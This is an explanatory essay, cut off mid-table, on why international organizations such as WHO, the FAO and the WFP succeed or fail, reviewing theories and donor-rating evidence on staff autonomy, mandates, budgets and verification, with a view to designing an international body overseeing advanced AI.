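# When international organizations perform, and what this implies for a body overseeing advanced AI

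## What an international organization is and what counts as performing well

An international organization is a body that three or more states set up for a common purpose, with regular meetings and a permanent staff. Governments have founded them since 1815, when the Congress of Vienna created a commission to manage shipping on the Rhine, and they now work in areas including trade, whaling, telephone standards and nuclear inspection. The standard catalogue, Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*, covers the two centuries to 2014 and lists 534 organizations, according to RDocumentation's *igoR*, the manual of a software package for reading the data. Correlates of War's *IGO codebook v2.1* requires an organization to have a secretariat, a headquarters and a full meeting of its members at least once every ten years, so even a regional body with a small office and rare summits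 counts as one organization, just as the World Bank does.

Some international organizations change what governments do. Others meet for decades without visible result, and some have closed. Gutner and Thompson (2010), in *The politics of IO performance*, found that political scientists had until then given little attention to why. The answer matters for proposals to create an international body to oversee advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them), because governments would have to build it from the same parts as any other international organization.

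### The parts of an organization

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, has all the usual parts. According to WHO's *World Health Assembly* page, member states send delegations to the Assembly, the governing body, which sets policy, appoints the Director-General, supervises the finances and approves the budget. The Director-General heads the secretariat, the permanent staff, which numbered 8,569 in 2025. The mandate, the tasks and subjects the members have formally given the organization, comes from a constitution whose aim is the highest possible level of health for all peoples.

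Power at WHO is split between the staff and the member states, which makes the organization's performance harder to judge. Drawing on almost three decades inside the UN system, Sheikh and Ren (2026) point out in *Are WHO Member States Ready For Fundamental Change?* that a Director-General can set priorities and propose reforms, but only member states can make the decisions those reforms depend on. When WHO performs poorly, the staff may have worked badly, or the members may have withheld a decision or the money. Gutner and Thompson therefore treat performance as the product of both groups.

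The staff have much more freedom in spending some kinds of money than others. Assessed contributions are dues that every member must pay. The United Nations works out each country's share mainly from its GDP, according to WHO's *Assessed contributions* page, and the Assembly approves the scale every two years. Voluntary contributions are sums that governments, foundations and others choose to give. Donors can give without conditions, but most earmark the money, naming the programme it must serve and often the period in which the staff must spend it. In 2022–23, WHO classed 87% of its voluntary income as tightly earmarked and only 6.6% as fully flexible.

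Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly recap* reports that voluntary contributions made up 83% of WHO's $3.1 billion revenue in 2025. Staff could not move most of that money to neglected subjects such as noncommunicable diseases. According to WHO, members agreed in 2022 to raise dues from 16% of the budget to half of the core budget by 2030–31. Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget* puts the share for 2026–27 at 40%. Part of that rise came from WHO cutting its planned budget for the period from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, since the same dues would have covered only about 32% of the larger budget. Some members also don't pay their dues on time, and unpaid dues reached $184 million by the 2026 Assembly. The United States accounted for three quarters of the amount missing for 2025, but another 46 members had also failed to pay that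 year's dues on time.

### Output, outcome and impact

Researchers judge an organization's achievements at three levels. Output is the rules, decisions and programmes the organization produces. Outcome is the change in behaviour among the governments, firms or people it targets, and impact is the change in the underlying problem. *The Performance of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the terms with an endangered species. A resolution to protect the animal is output, governments carrying it out is outcome, and the effect on the animal's numbers is impact.

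An organization can do well on its outputs and much worse on the outcomes they are meant to produce. According to WHO's *Executive Overview* of its results for 2024–25, the organization met six of its seven output indicators for preparing countries for health emergencies. The aim was for one billion more people to be better protected from emergencies in 2025 than in 2018, but the estimate was 698 million, and 66% of countries reported disruptions to disease surveillance as funding fell. Weaker output elsewhere partly explains the gap, since WHO met only three of its eight indicators for detecting and responding to emergencies. The 698 million figure is also an estimate of people better protected, not a count of deaths avoided.

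WHO's Pandemic Agreement is a starker case. The Assembly adopted it in May 2025, and any tally of decisions would include it. But this large output does not yet bind anyone, because it does not open for signature until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that result. Governments were still negotiating the annex in November 2026 and hope to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

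Outcomes can also exceed their target when an organization misses many of its output targets. WHO had aimed for one billion more people living healthier lives, and Global Issues' *WHO says billions saw health gains in 2025 despite funding cuts* (2026) reports that the figure reached 1.75 billion. Yet WHO met only 50.4% of its output indicators across all its programmes. Rising incomes and national laws may account for much of the gain, and the totals alone don't show how much of it WHO caused.

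### Why performance is hard to measure

Gutner and Thompson start with what they call the "eye of the beholder" problem, that people judging an organization want different things from it. Whaling and non-whaling members of the International Whaling Commission rate it in opposite ways. Bankers may be content with the International Monetary Fund's results while campaigners condemn its neglect of poverty. When the United States went to war in Iraq in 2003 without the UN Security Council's approval, some scholars took this as proof that the Council was irrelevant and others as a sign that it had worked properly. Better data would not settle these disagreements, because they are about what the organization is for.

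Governments may also want something other than the official aim. A weak organization can suit members who would prefer that nothing happen. This helps explain how "zombie" organizations, which keep their offices and meetings but make no progress on their mandates, can last. Gutner and Thompson advise researchers to set a baseline before judging performance by specifying the objective, the date and, if necessary, the group whose standpoint they are using. This makes verdicts comparable, although the choice of baseline is still not neutral.

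Their other main worry is that evaluators will measure whatever is convenient. They picture performance as a pyramid, with specific tasks and procedures at the base, intermediate results such as compliance in the middle, and effects on the central problem at the top. Numbers are easiest to collect at the base, where a secretariat can count the reports it published or the officials it trained. It also has reasons to prefer such numbers, since it competes with other organizations for money and wants to justify past decisions. WHO published a score of 50.4%, which shows that self-evaluation can be unflattering, but the staff still helps decide what goes into the score.

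Doing the everyday work well may be necessary for good results, but it does not guarantee them. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization could collect catch data efficiently and monitor fishing well while fish stocks ran down. Gutner and Thompson would not blame it for the depletion. Nor would they blame the UN's human rights office, which can train officials and shame governments but cannot stop abuses. This is fair to the staff, but it leaves open whether the organization is worth having. Gutner and Thompson argue that measures of results work best when a fairly autonomous organization dominates its field and the problem has a solution that people can define and measure. Even then, researchers must account for the problem's difficulty, because mediocre work on an easy problem can produce better results than excellent work on a hard one.

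In a 2016 journal article, the final version of their argument, Tallberg and colleagues respond to these problems by measuring output. An organization largely controls its own decisions, so someone who wants to know whether majority voting helps can compare decisions without first separating out the effects of wars, recessions and domestic politics on later results. Output can also be compared across policy areas, whereas there is no common unit for comparing how an environmental rule and a human rights rule are carried out. Output also comes first in the causal chain, and an organization that cannot adopt policies has little chance of changing behaviour through them.

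Raw counts of decisions are hard to compare across organizations, because some governing bodies issue one declaration a year and others issue hundreds of decisions. Tallberg and colleagues therefore propose weighting the counts by factors such as text length, number of meetings and scope of mandate, or tracking each organization's changes over time. They would also record each decision's subject, its type (such as a regulation or a declaration), whether it is binding, and whom it targets. Without this sorting, a UN resolution marking the seventieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War counts the same as a binding rule. Tallberg and colleagues expect to find a class of "talking shop" organizations that produce many non-binding declarations, and they accept that output does not guarantee impact. Their method is a reasonable test of whether an organization can act, but other evidence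 is needed to judge whether its actions did any good.

### The selection problem

Judging performance by outcome rather than output adds a difficulty, because governments tend to join agreements they would have kept anyway. Their good behaviour after joining may therefore not be an effect of joining.

Suppose that ten states join a treaty against a destructive kind of fishing net. A few years later nine of them comply, a rate of 90%. But seven of the nine had no fleets that used the net, or were about to give it up for reasons of their own. The treaty changed the conduct of two states:

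effect = compliance with the treaty − compliance without it = 90% − 70% = 20 percentage points

Researchers can observe the 90% but not the 70%, because they cannot rerun the same years for the same ten states without the treaty. Comparing members with outsiders does not solve this problem. Suppose ten other states stayed out and only two of them avoid the net. Members then beat outsiders by 70 points, three and a half times the true effect of 20 points. The outsiders stayed out because they wanted to keep using the net, so their behavior does not show what the members would have done without the treaty.

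A stricter version of the treaty might also close some fishing grounds. Suppose only three of the ten states would have met all its requirements without the treaty, and seven comply. The compliance rate falls from 90% to 70%, so a ranking by compliance would put this version below the weaker one, even though it changes the behavior of four states instead of two.

A group of scholars found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement mattered little. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) largely accepts the finding but rejects the conclusion, arguing that states often comply because they have written treaties that ask for little beyond what they would have done anyway. *Do treaties constrain or screen?* (von Stein 2005) distinguishes between a treaty that constrains its members and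 one that only screens them, separating states already disposed to comply from the rest. Compliance figures look alike in both cases until the researcher accounts for why states joined. Selection can also hide a real effect. If peacekeepers go mainly to the most intractable wars, a raw comparison with other wars will make them look useless when they are not.

### Four features and the evidence about them

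The states that found an organization set the breadth of its mandate, the autonomy of its staff, the independence of its budget and its power to verify, all of which could affect how well it later performs. Staff are autonomous to the extent that governments don't interfere with their work. They may have more or less of this freedom in practice (actual autonomy) than the founding rules grant them (formal autonomy). A budget is independent to the extent that the organization can count on money that no single donor can steer or withdraw. Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or records, whether a state or firm is doing what it promised, while enforcement means penalizing a party that has broken its promise. WHO, for example, has a very broad mandate, from tobacco to Ebola, but its income is mostly earmarked and it cannot inspect a country without that country's consent.

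The effect of some of these features is hard to predict. Tallberg and colleagues note that an autonomous staff may advance policy or become dysfunctional, and that a broad mandate may help an organization or leave it unfocused. In the studies that Gutner and Thompson introduce, some autonomy and clearer mandates tend to go with better performance. In one of them, the World Trade Organization's reviews of national trade policies improved where governments did not micromanage the staff. But most of these studies are qualitative accounts of one or two organizations, which is too few to support a general rule.

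Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the question. Theory gives reasons to expect an effect, but those reasons need testing. *Beyond institutional design* (Lall 2017) compares performance using donor governments' ratings, which put unlike organizations on a single scale set by the donors. Counts of decisions show whether a governing body can act, and survival shows whether an organization is still active, not whether it is useful. Project and budget records can link the people who pay and decide to results in particular places, but mainly for organizations that run projects. Statistical estimates of the effects of treaties and peace missions come closest to measuring outcome and impact, but they are only as good as their handling of selection bias. Case histories trace how an inspection or a refusal had its effect, in a handful of cases that may not be typical. Experiments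 handle selection bias best because they assign the treatment at random. They suit narrow interventions, such as sending election observers to some places and not others, but researchers cannot randomly assign states to a treaty.

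## Theories of why organizations succeed or fail

Political scientists disagree about why international organizations fail. Realists think powerful states never let them matter. Others blame rules that don't fit the problem, self-serving staff, or the governments that created the organization. People designing a new body will therefore want governments to supervise it closely if they distrust its staff, but not if they distrust the governments themselves.

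### Powerful states and well-fitted rules

Realists see world politics as a contest for power and survival among states that have no authority above them. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argues that the strongest states create and shape institutions to keep or enlarge their share of power, so institutions reflect the distribution of power and have very little effect of their own. He accepts that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he credits the peace in Cold War Europe to the balance between two superpowers. In his view, the United States used NATO to manage its side of that balance.

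Mearsheimer argues that two worries limit cooperation between states. The first is that a partner will gain more. If a deal would bring one state 10 and its rival 6, the rival may refuse even though it would benefit, because the other state could turn its extra 4 into military strength. The second is that a partner will cheat, especially in military matters, where new weapons can shift the balance quickly. States still make deals that roughly match the distribution of power and ease the fear of cheating, as the superpowers did in their arms control agreements. A realist can therefore expect inspection to help great powers conclude a deal they already want, but not to make them want one.

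Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why major states would spend heavily on expanding institutions that don't matter. They were not satisfied with Mearsheimer's answer that American policymakers had an ideological dislike of realism. Ruggie, also replying in 1995, pointed out that American leaders after 1945 had institutional aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and kept to them despite realist opposition at home. Both replies show that leaders believed institutions mattered, but not that the leaders were right. How slowly institutions change is a better argument against the view that they merely reflect the distribution of power. Japan and Germany have become far more powerful since 1945, but have never been able to undo the 1944–45 decision that left them out of the Security Council's permanent membership.

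That example comes from Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, which belongs to a more hopeful tradition. Functionalists hold that states create organizations to solve problems they cannot solve separately. They start from the Folk theorem in game theory, which shows that self-interested players who expect to keep meeting can sustain cooperation, because each knows that the other will stop cooperating if it cheats. In practice, cooperation can fail because the temptation to cheat is strong, the parties disagree about how to share the gains, there are too many of them, or they cannot see what the others are doing. Koremenos and colleagues conjecture that states choose an organization's features to address whichever of these obstacles they face.

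A mandate should become broader when members want different things, because a wider agenda lets them trade concessions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. But each added subject slows bargaining, gives members another chance to hold out for a better deal, and raises the risk that failure on one subject will spread to the rest. States should set up central monitoring when they cannot observe one another's conduct. They should give more votes to members who contribute more, and keep vetoes when they are unsure about the future. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to grant a central staff only limited powers, since governments worry about waste and officials who expand their own authority.

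If this is right, no design feature is good in itself, and the selection problem also affects comparisons between designs. States may use inspectors only where the temptation to cheat is greatest, so cheating could be more common under treaties with inspectors than under treaties without them, even if every inspector reduced it.

Koremenos and colleagues admit that states misread their circumstances and make mistakes, but still expect them to abandon institutions that bring them no long-run benefit, or to move the work elsewhere. The countries that generate most patents, for example, moved intellectual property to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which had better means of enforcement than the specialized agency for the subject. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, reject the assumption that states shut down organizations that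 fail. They argue that many organizations repeatedly produce self-defeating results without their members punishing them, let alone closing them.

### The staff as the danger

Economists treat governments as principals, who hand over a task, and staff as agents, who carry it out. Agents know more about the work and may have other aims. The economist Roland Vaubel applied this idea to international organizations. In Lall's summary of the argument, watching the staff is expensive and no contract can cover every case, so officials gain enough freedom to pursue larger budgets and more influence rather than what member states want. On this view, the remedy is tighter control, and an independent budget would make matters worse because it removes the most obvious way for governments to discipline the staff.

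Barnett and Finnemore also think an autonomous staff can do harm, but they do not think greed is needed to explain it. Bureaucracies draw their authority from general, impersonal rules, which can lead officials to care more about the rules than the mission. If a relief agency could release food only against three signed receipts, for example, its officials could leave grain in the warehouse during a famine and believe they had done their job properly. Barnett and Finnemore call behaviour dysfunctional when it undermines the organization's stated goals, and reserve "pathology" for dysfunction that stems from bureaucratic culture. They also doubt that all staffs want their organizations to grow, since many NATO officials opposed the alliance's expansion.

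The two accounts call for different responses, although Lall groups them together as theories of "rogue" agencies. Governments can respond to empire-building by cutting budgets and demanding reports, but more reporting could easily make an obsession with procedure worse.

Neither account explains when staff with their own aims can act on them. In *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, Cortell and Peterson argue that a broad mandate and a wide set of policy tools give staff more opportunities to act independently, but that these are worth little if staff need members' approval before each use. Voting rules also matter because they affect how easily members can agree to rein in the staff. In one of their two cases, WHO first issued travel warnings during the SARS epidemic, a change its medical staff brought about with support from some member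 states.

Whether an act of this kind is a failure depends on the standard used to judge it. States have strengthened their oversight partly because they thought some staffs had overstepped their mandates, according to *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt 2022). But a government may object to a travel warning because it hurts tourism, even when the warning protects health. Complaints from members are therefore poor evidence that an autonomous staff performs badly.

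### Governments as the danger

Lall accepts that states found organizations to serve common interests and that officials have interests of their own, but he thinks states are more likely than officials to cause trouble. Officials who want a larger budget will usually do better if donors think the organization works. Those who want influence need a reputation for competence, because they cannot command governments and mostly have to persuade them. Surveys and ethnographic studies also suggest that many officials believe in their organization's mission, perhaps because people who share its aims are more likely to apply for the jobs.

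Governments have reasons to change their behaviour once an international organization exists. Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, calls this the "Jekyll and Hyde problem". Before the founding, a state gains little by designing the body to serve itself, since the others would not join willingly. Afterwards the body has information, pooled money and the standing that comes from representing many countries, and governments can use these for narrow national purposes. Its work also produces winners and losers that nobody foresaw, and elections bring in governments with new priorities.

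A small example shows why a government might damage an organization it values. Ten states set up a fund to fight crop disease wherever it is worst. Later, one of them wants to divert money to an ally that has few outbreaks. The diversion is worth 4 to that government, but the ten members lose harvests worth 10, or 1 each. The government gains 3 overall, while the group loses 6. Other members can make the same calculation about their own allies.

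Governments could try to prevent this by writing the staff's independence into the founding rules, but those rules would be hard to enforce. When a country makes its central bank independent, so that politicians cannot lower interest rates before an election, its legal system can uphold that independence. No court or police force has the power to punish a government that ignores an international organization's rules on who proposes policies or drafts the budget. Other members could object, but each would prefer to leave the quarrel to someone else. The powerful states best placed to enforce the rules often have the strongest reasons to break them, and campaign groups rarely see breaches of internal procedure.

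Better drafting would not solve the problem either, because the founders cannot foresee every future threat to their interests and so often misjudge how much freedom to give the staff. Changing the rules later usually takes a large majority, so it is easier to ignore them. Breaking rules does hurt a government's reputation somewhat, so Lall's 2017 article predicted a weak positive link between formal and actual autonomy. The 2023 book predicts no consistent link.

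Lall defines actual autonomy by three conditions: the staff sets the agenda by proposing policies, drafting the budget and preparing the governing body's work; no single state can veto decisions; and the organization has money from sources other than states, such as foundations or fees for its services. Because budget independence is part of autonomy in this theory, a study that treats the two as separate causes would not quite test what Lall proposes.

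He opens with the American break with WHO during the Covid-19 pandemic. President Trump halted funding in April 2020, and in July his administration gave notice that the United States would leave. President Biden reversed both decisions in January 2021, but by then WHO had lost tens of millions of dollars and some of its credibility. The episode shows how vulnerable an organization is to the decisions of its largest donor. It is a weaker example of governments ignoring founding rules, because much of the American money was voluntary.

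Lall's first explanation for why some staffs are freer than others is their working alliances with charities, companies, research bodies and other international organizations. Partners who help design or carry out programmes have a stake in the results. They can lobby governments at home, publicize interference, supply expertise and contribute money. Partners who only lend their names give no such protection, however many there are. In the article, Lall adds that partners must want much the same policies as the organization and have resources that are large relative to its own, because governments have more to gain from capturing a rich organization than a poor one. The book stresses the number and variety of partners.

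The other protection is work that governments find hard to follow. In the article, this means technically complex work that requires years of specialized training. Delegates who do not fully understand a proposal cannot easily write a rival one or work out how it will affect their country. The staff can also earn money by selling its expertise. The book widens the idea to any task that is hard to monitor, including field operations far from headquarters. UNICEF, the UN agency for children, has about 14,000 staff, 84% of them in country and regional offices. The wider idea also covers allocating loans and designing economic programmes, and critics have repeatedly accused the boards of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund of rubber-stamping what their staffs propose.

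Lall counts hosting negotiations, providing technical assistance and monitoring compliance among the tasks that governments can easily watch. Most organizations monitor compliance by asking states to report on themselves, as the International Labour Organization does, so the staff learns little that governments don't already know. This reasoning may not apply to an inspectorate that has its own instruments and sends its own people into the field. Its work would be more like the specialized operations that Lall expects to shield staff from governments.

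Vaubel and Lall agree that a staff gains freedom when it knows more than governments do, but they draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about how the staff will use that freedom. Lall's argument requires only that officials on average favour the organization's goals more than governments do, not that they are selfless. This is plausible for vaccination or famine relief, where the goal is clear and attracts committed people, but less obvious where officials regulate an industry that might later employ them. A partner, such as a foundation or company, that helps an organization resist one government's pressure may also want something in return, and Lall says less about this danger than about interference by states.

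Lall's theory also makes cause and effect hard to separate. Good results give governments more to lose by interfering and attract money from outside donors, which makes the staff freer still. Poor results do the reverse. Lall expects the process to begin with a change in autonomy, but autonomy and performance would be correlated whichever came first. His own tests, based on donor ratings and a survey of officials, have this problem.

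### Why states keep their promises

An organization with capable, independent staff can still fail because its members do not keep their agreements. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), argued that deliberate cheating is rarely the reason, since governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests and generally mean to keep them. They may fall short because the wording is unclear, because they lack the money or skills, or because they need time to change an industry or a body of law. A government can sign a ban on an industrial chemical without having a laboratory to identify it or customs officers trained to look for it. Chayes and Chayes thought sanctions were too costly and too rarely used to help much. They preferred regular reporting, talks to settle disputes about meaning, and technical assistance.

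Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that compliance is often high because the agreements are shallow. Deeper agreements, which require states to change their behavior more, generally create a stronger temptation to cheat and so need stronger enforcement.

A simple model shows where the two sides differ. A state that is able to comply will do so if

gain from cheating < chance of detection × cost imposed if caught

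Suppose cheating would bring a gain of 10. The table gives the expected penalty in four situations.

| Cost imposed if caught | Detection chance 0.2 | Detection chance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4, so the state cheats | 16, so the state complies |
| 5 | 1, so the state cheats | 4, so the state cheats |

If a state would gain 10 by cheating, a penalty of 20 deters it once the chance of detection passes 0.5, but a penalty of 5 leaves cheating profitable even with perfect inspection. Severe penalties can make up for weak inspection, since a penalty of 60 and a detection chance of 0.2 give an expected penalty of 12. But the state has to believe the penalty will be imposed. Koremenos and colleagues point out that members usually have to apply sanctions themselves, and will do so only if they have reason to.

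The objection from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom applies when members gain less from cheating. If the gain is only 3, a 0.2 chance of detection and a loss of 20 if caught are enough to deter cheating, because the expected loss is 4. An observer would see full compliance with hardly any inspection and might conclude that enforcement was unnecessary. But the same arrangements would fail if the members then agreed to a more demanding promise that raised the gain from cheating to 10.

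Chayes and Chayes would say that the model leaves out the most common case. A government without a laboratory or trained officers cannot comply, however high the penalty or certain the detection. It needs help, and punishment may leave it with even less money to comply. Monitoring is still useful because it can show whether a government is unwilling or unable to comply. Koremenos and colleagues similarly argue that centralized information helps states decide whether a lapse deserves retaliation or can be excused.

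The penalty for being caught can be a fine or an embargo, but it can also be a damaged reputation, trouble with voters, retaliation by trading partners or expulsion from a group whose benefits the state values. States typically obey WTO rulings although the WTO has no power to enforce them. If exposure alone is embarrassing, better inspection raises both the chance of detection and the penalty. The model treats these as separate numbers, so it may understate what inspectors can achieve against a government that cares about its reputation, though it is probably about right for one that does not. The estimates of treaty effects later on are relevant to how often enforcement changes what states do.

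### What the theories predict

The theories conflict most directly over staff autonomy. Evidence that organizations with freer staffs perform better would support Lall's account and count against Vaubel's. Koremenos and colleagues could still reply that states had granted autonomy where they expected it to work. They would find it harder to explain evidence that actual autonomy matters and formal autonomy doesn't, because in their view the rules that states negotiate matter most. *The Political Economy of International Organizations (2016)*, a review of the empirical research, finds that a focus on states alone misses the influence of politicians, officials, interest groups and voters, which supports part of what Vaubel and Lall agree on.

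Few of these theorists discuss all four features, so several entries in the table are inferences from their arguments.

| Explanation | Broader mandate | More autonomous staff | More independent budget | More power to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism: Mearsheimer | Little effect | Little effect, since powerful states prevail | Little effect | Helps only with bargains that great powers already want |
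| Rational design: Koremenos and colleagues | Helps when members can trade across subjects, but slows bargaining | Helps where the problem requires it | Uncommon, since large contributors want control | Helps when states cannot see one another's conduct |
| Self-interested staff: Vaubel | Harms, by giving officials more room to expand | Harms | Harms | No clear prediction |
| Bureaucratic culture: Barnett and Finnemore | Harms if it brings conflicting goals | Can harm even when officials are sincere | No clear prediction | Can harm if procedure displaces the purpose |
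| Interference by governments: Lall | No clear prediction | Helps if staff have it in practice; formal autonomy does little | Helps | Does little to protect staff who rely on states' own reports |
| Lack of capacity: Chayes and Chayes | Helps if it adds technical assistance | No clear prediction | Helps if it pays for assistance | Helps to find states that need support |
| Shallow promises: Downs, Rocke and Barsoom | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Helps with demanding promises if cheating also carries a sufficient cost |

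## Government ratings of organizations and the autonomy of their staff

Vaubel and Lall make opposite predictions about what happens when an organization's staff escape government control. Testing these predictions requires a measure of performance that covers many organizations. Donor governments began to supply one around 2008, when they started grading the organizations they fund to see where their money was doing the most good. Lall collected grades for 53 organizations and compared them with how much freedom each organization's staff had, on paper and in practice.

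### How donors grade organizations

The 2017 article uses assessments by five governments. Britain and Australia each covered 41 of the 53 organizations, the Netherlands 31, Sweden 23 and Denmark 17. British and Australian assessors consulted governments, charities, businesses and the organizations' own officials, and checked what they heard against figures such as an index of aid transparency. They graded each organization on its results, contribution to international goals, attention to cost, financial management, openness and planning. The other three governments relied mostly on their own ministries and embassies and used fewer criteria. Denmark gave a single overall mark. Organizations that did well on one criterion usually did well on the others, so Lall merged each government's grades into one index.

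Donor governments' grades tend to agree, though they should conflict if donors simply rewarded organizations that served their own foreign policies. The average correlation between two governments' grades is 0.49, on a scale where 0 means that the grades are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall in exact step. British grades fit the others best, at 0.67, and Danish grades worst, at 0.30. Lall calls this a high degree of consensus, but that overstates the agreement, because at a correlation of 0.49 one government's grades account for only about a quarter of the variation in another's.

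The governments also relied on some of the same evidence. All five used surveys by the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN), a group of donor countries that evaluates organizations jointly. In his 2023 book, Lall also lists the British assessment among the sources for the Danish and Dutch ones. Shared evidence would produce some agreement even if the assessors' own judgments differed. As another check, Lall compared the grades with MOPAN's surveys, which reflect opinion in developing countries, and found an average correlation of 0.44. This check is weakened because the assessors had already used those surveys to set the grades.

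### Scoring autonomy on paper and in practice

Lall turns his three conditions for actual autonomy into a score from 0 to 6. Control of the agenda is worth up to three points, one each for proposing policies, drafting the budget and preparing the governing body's agenda. Voting adds 1 if the governing body usually decides by majority, 0.5 if it needs a larger majority and 0 if it needs unanimity. Funding adds the share of contributions that comes from non-state sources and the share of total income that the organization earns itself, each as a fraction between 0 and 1.

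The points for agenda and voting come from a survey of the heads of all 53 organizations, and the funding shares come from financial accounts for 2009–11. To measure formal autonomy, Lall checked founding treaties and rules of procedure for the same six features.

After rounding, the two scores differ for almost four fifths of the organizations, and in about 40% of those cases the gap is at least two points. Their correlation is only 0.35. Lall reports that this is not statistically significant, although by the standard formula a correlation of that size across 53 cases would be. Written rules were therefore a poor guide to how much freedom staff really had, though they may have been of some use.

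### What the grades show

Lall then tested whether autonomy predicts each of the five governments' grades and their average, after adjusting for an organization's age, its number of staff and whether it has offices in the field. Actual autonomy predicted the British, Australian, Dutch and Swedish grades and the average, but not the grades from Denmark, which had graded only 17 organizations. Formal autonomy did not predict any of the five governments' grades or their average.

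Only the test on the average grade includes all 53 organizations. The grade runs from 0 to 1. If two organizations were the same size and age and both had field offices, the one with an extra point of actual autonomy would be expected to have a grade 0.111 higher.

| Part of the score | Seed Fund | Harbour Council |
|---|---|---|
| Staff propose policies | Yes: 1 | No: 0 |
| Staff draft the budget | Yes: 1 | Yes: 1 |
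| Staff prepare the agenda | Yes: 1 | No: 0 |
| Usual way of deciding | Majority: 1 | Unanimity: 0 |
| Contributions from non-state sources | 20%: 0.20 | 5%: 0.05 |
| Income it earns itself | 10%: 0.10 | 5%: 0.05 |
| Actual autonomy | 4.3 | 1.1 |

predicted difference in grade = 0.111 × (4.3 − 1.1) = 0.36

If the Harbour Council had a grade of 0.40, the Seed Fund's predicted grade would be 0.76. The gap is large, but the two organizations are very far apart in autonomy, by about three standard deviations. Actual autonomy and the three adjustments together explain 22% of the variation in grades, so many organizations do much better or worse than one would predict from their autonomy.

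The corresponding figure for formal autonomy is 0.018, with a margin of error from about −0.03 to 0.06. An effect as large as 0.111 is therefore unlikely, but the weak positive effect that Lall predicted in the article is still possible.

Funding has little effect in this calculation. If the Harbour Council raised its share of non-state contributions from 5% to 25%, its predicted grade would rise by 0.02. Letting the staff prepare the agenda would add 0.11. But these figures follow from the decision to add up the six parts with equal weight. Lall does not estimate the effect of funding separately, so the results don't show whether an independent budget helps.

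### Two food agencies in Rome

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP) are both UN bodies based in Rome. At the time of the 2017 article, each had nearly every state as a member, a mandate to improve food security, and about 4,000 full-time staff. Yet in the combined British and Australian grades for 50 organizations, the WFP ranked eighth and the FAO ranked fifth from the bottom.

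The founding rules of both give staff wide powers. The FAO's constitution makes its Director-General responsible for proposing action, drafting the budget and setting the agenda, and lets the governing bodies decide most matters by majority vote. In practice, committees of state delegates propose the main policies and the budget, and the governing bodies nearly always wait for consensus. A senior FAO official told Lall that "the rules say one thing, but member states do something else". Large food exporters, led by the United States, blocked a 1946 plan for a world food reserve because they feared it would lower farm prices. Rich countries later withheld or delayed contributions when developing countries asked for more field programmes.

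In practice, WFP staff write the plans and the budget, and the board approves most of what they propose. During the Cold War, staff won approval for projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other Soviet allies, although the United States, historically the largest donor, informally opposed them. Statistical studies have found that WFP aid goes mainly to countries in need, with little sign that donors' political interests influence it. The WFP fed 15 million people in 1980 and an average of 97 million a year in the decade before the article. About 7% of its spending over its lifetime has gone to administration, compared with about a fifth at the FAO.

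Lall attributes the WFP's freedom partly to its difficult logistics, which delegates cannot easily second-guess, and partly to its roughly 1,250 partner charities. Some of these charities lobbied the United States to drop its opposition to buying food near the people who need it instead of shipping it from donor countries. The FAO had fewer useful allies, and 58% of its partnerships existed only in name.

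Funding sources explain little of the difference. Over the decade before the article, the FAO received 12% of its contributions from non-state sources and the WFP 15%. The FAO generated 3% of its income itself and the WFP 5%. Both depended overwhelmingly on governments for money, but governments interfered far more in one than in the other.

The Cold War cases also suggest that written rules matter more than the statistics imply. The WFP's board usually decides by consensus but can take a majority vote if consensus fails. In most of these cases, the United States did not block consensus because it expected to lose the vote. A formal rule can therefore protect the staff even when nobody invokes it, and a survey question about how a board usually decides would not capture this effect.

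The comparison is also uneven. Lall judges the WFP largely on outputs, such as people fed and tonnes delivered, but faults the FAO on impact, because the number of undernourished people in the world had barely changed in forty years. The WFP did not greatly change that number either. Delivering food in an emergency is also easier to do visibly well than persuading governments to reform their agriculture, so the FAO's low standing may partly reflect a harder job.

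### The 2023 book and four health organizations

For the book, Lall enlarged the dataset to 54 organizations, added MOPAN's evaluations and followed the grades from 2008 to 2018. He also corrected a weakness in the article's autonomy index, under which a development bank could earn a full point for majority voting even if rich members held most of the votes. In the book, an organization earns that point only if its members have equal votes.

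Actual autonomy still predicts higher grades from every assessor. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between organizations, is associated with a move from the 50th percentile of the ranking to the 74th. A similar increase in formal autonomy is associated with a move to the 52nd. The correlation between the two kinds of autonomy has fallen to −0.05, effectively zero. Staff generally have more control over the agenda in practice than on paper, but governments are much less willing to outvote one another than the rules allow. In almost half the organizations, the governing body may decide by majority but seeks consensus in practice.

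MOPAN's grades support the theory least. They have the weakest link with autonomy and agree least with the other assessments, at an average correlation of 0.28. They cover only 26 organizations, so this could be chance. But MOPAN directly surveys charities, researchers, businesses and officials in developing countries, so its grades should depend less on the opinions of donor governments.

The book adds a third Rome agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development, which finances rural projects. It then compares four health organizations in Geneva: WHO, the UN's joint programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS), the vaccine alliance Gavi, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. In the table, autonomy scores range from 0 to 6, and a grade of 0 is about average for the dataset.

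| Organization | Main work | Formal autonomy | Actual autonomy | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAO | Data, advice and voluntary codes | 5.00 | 1.22 | −0.84 |
| WFP | Delivering food aid | 5.67 | 3.53 | 0.81 |
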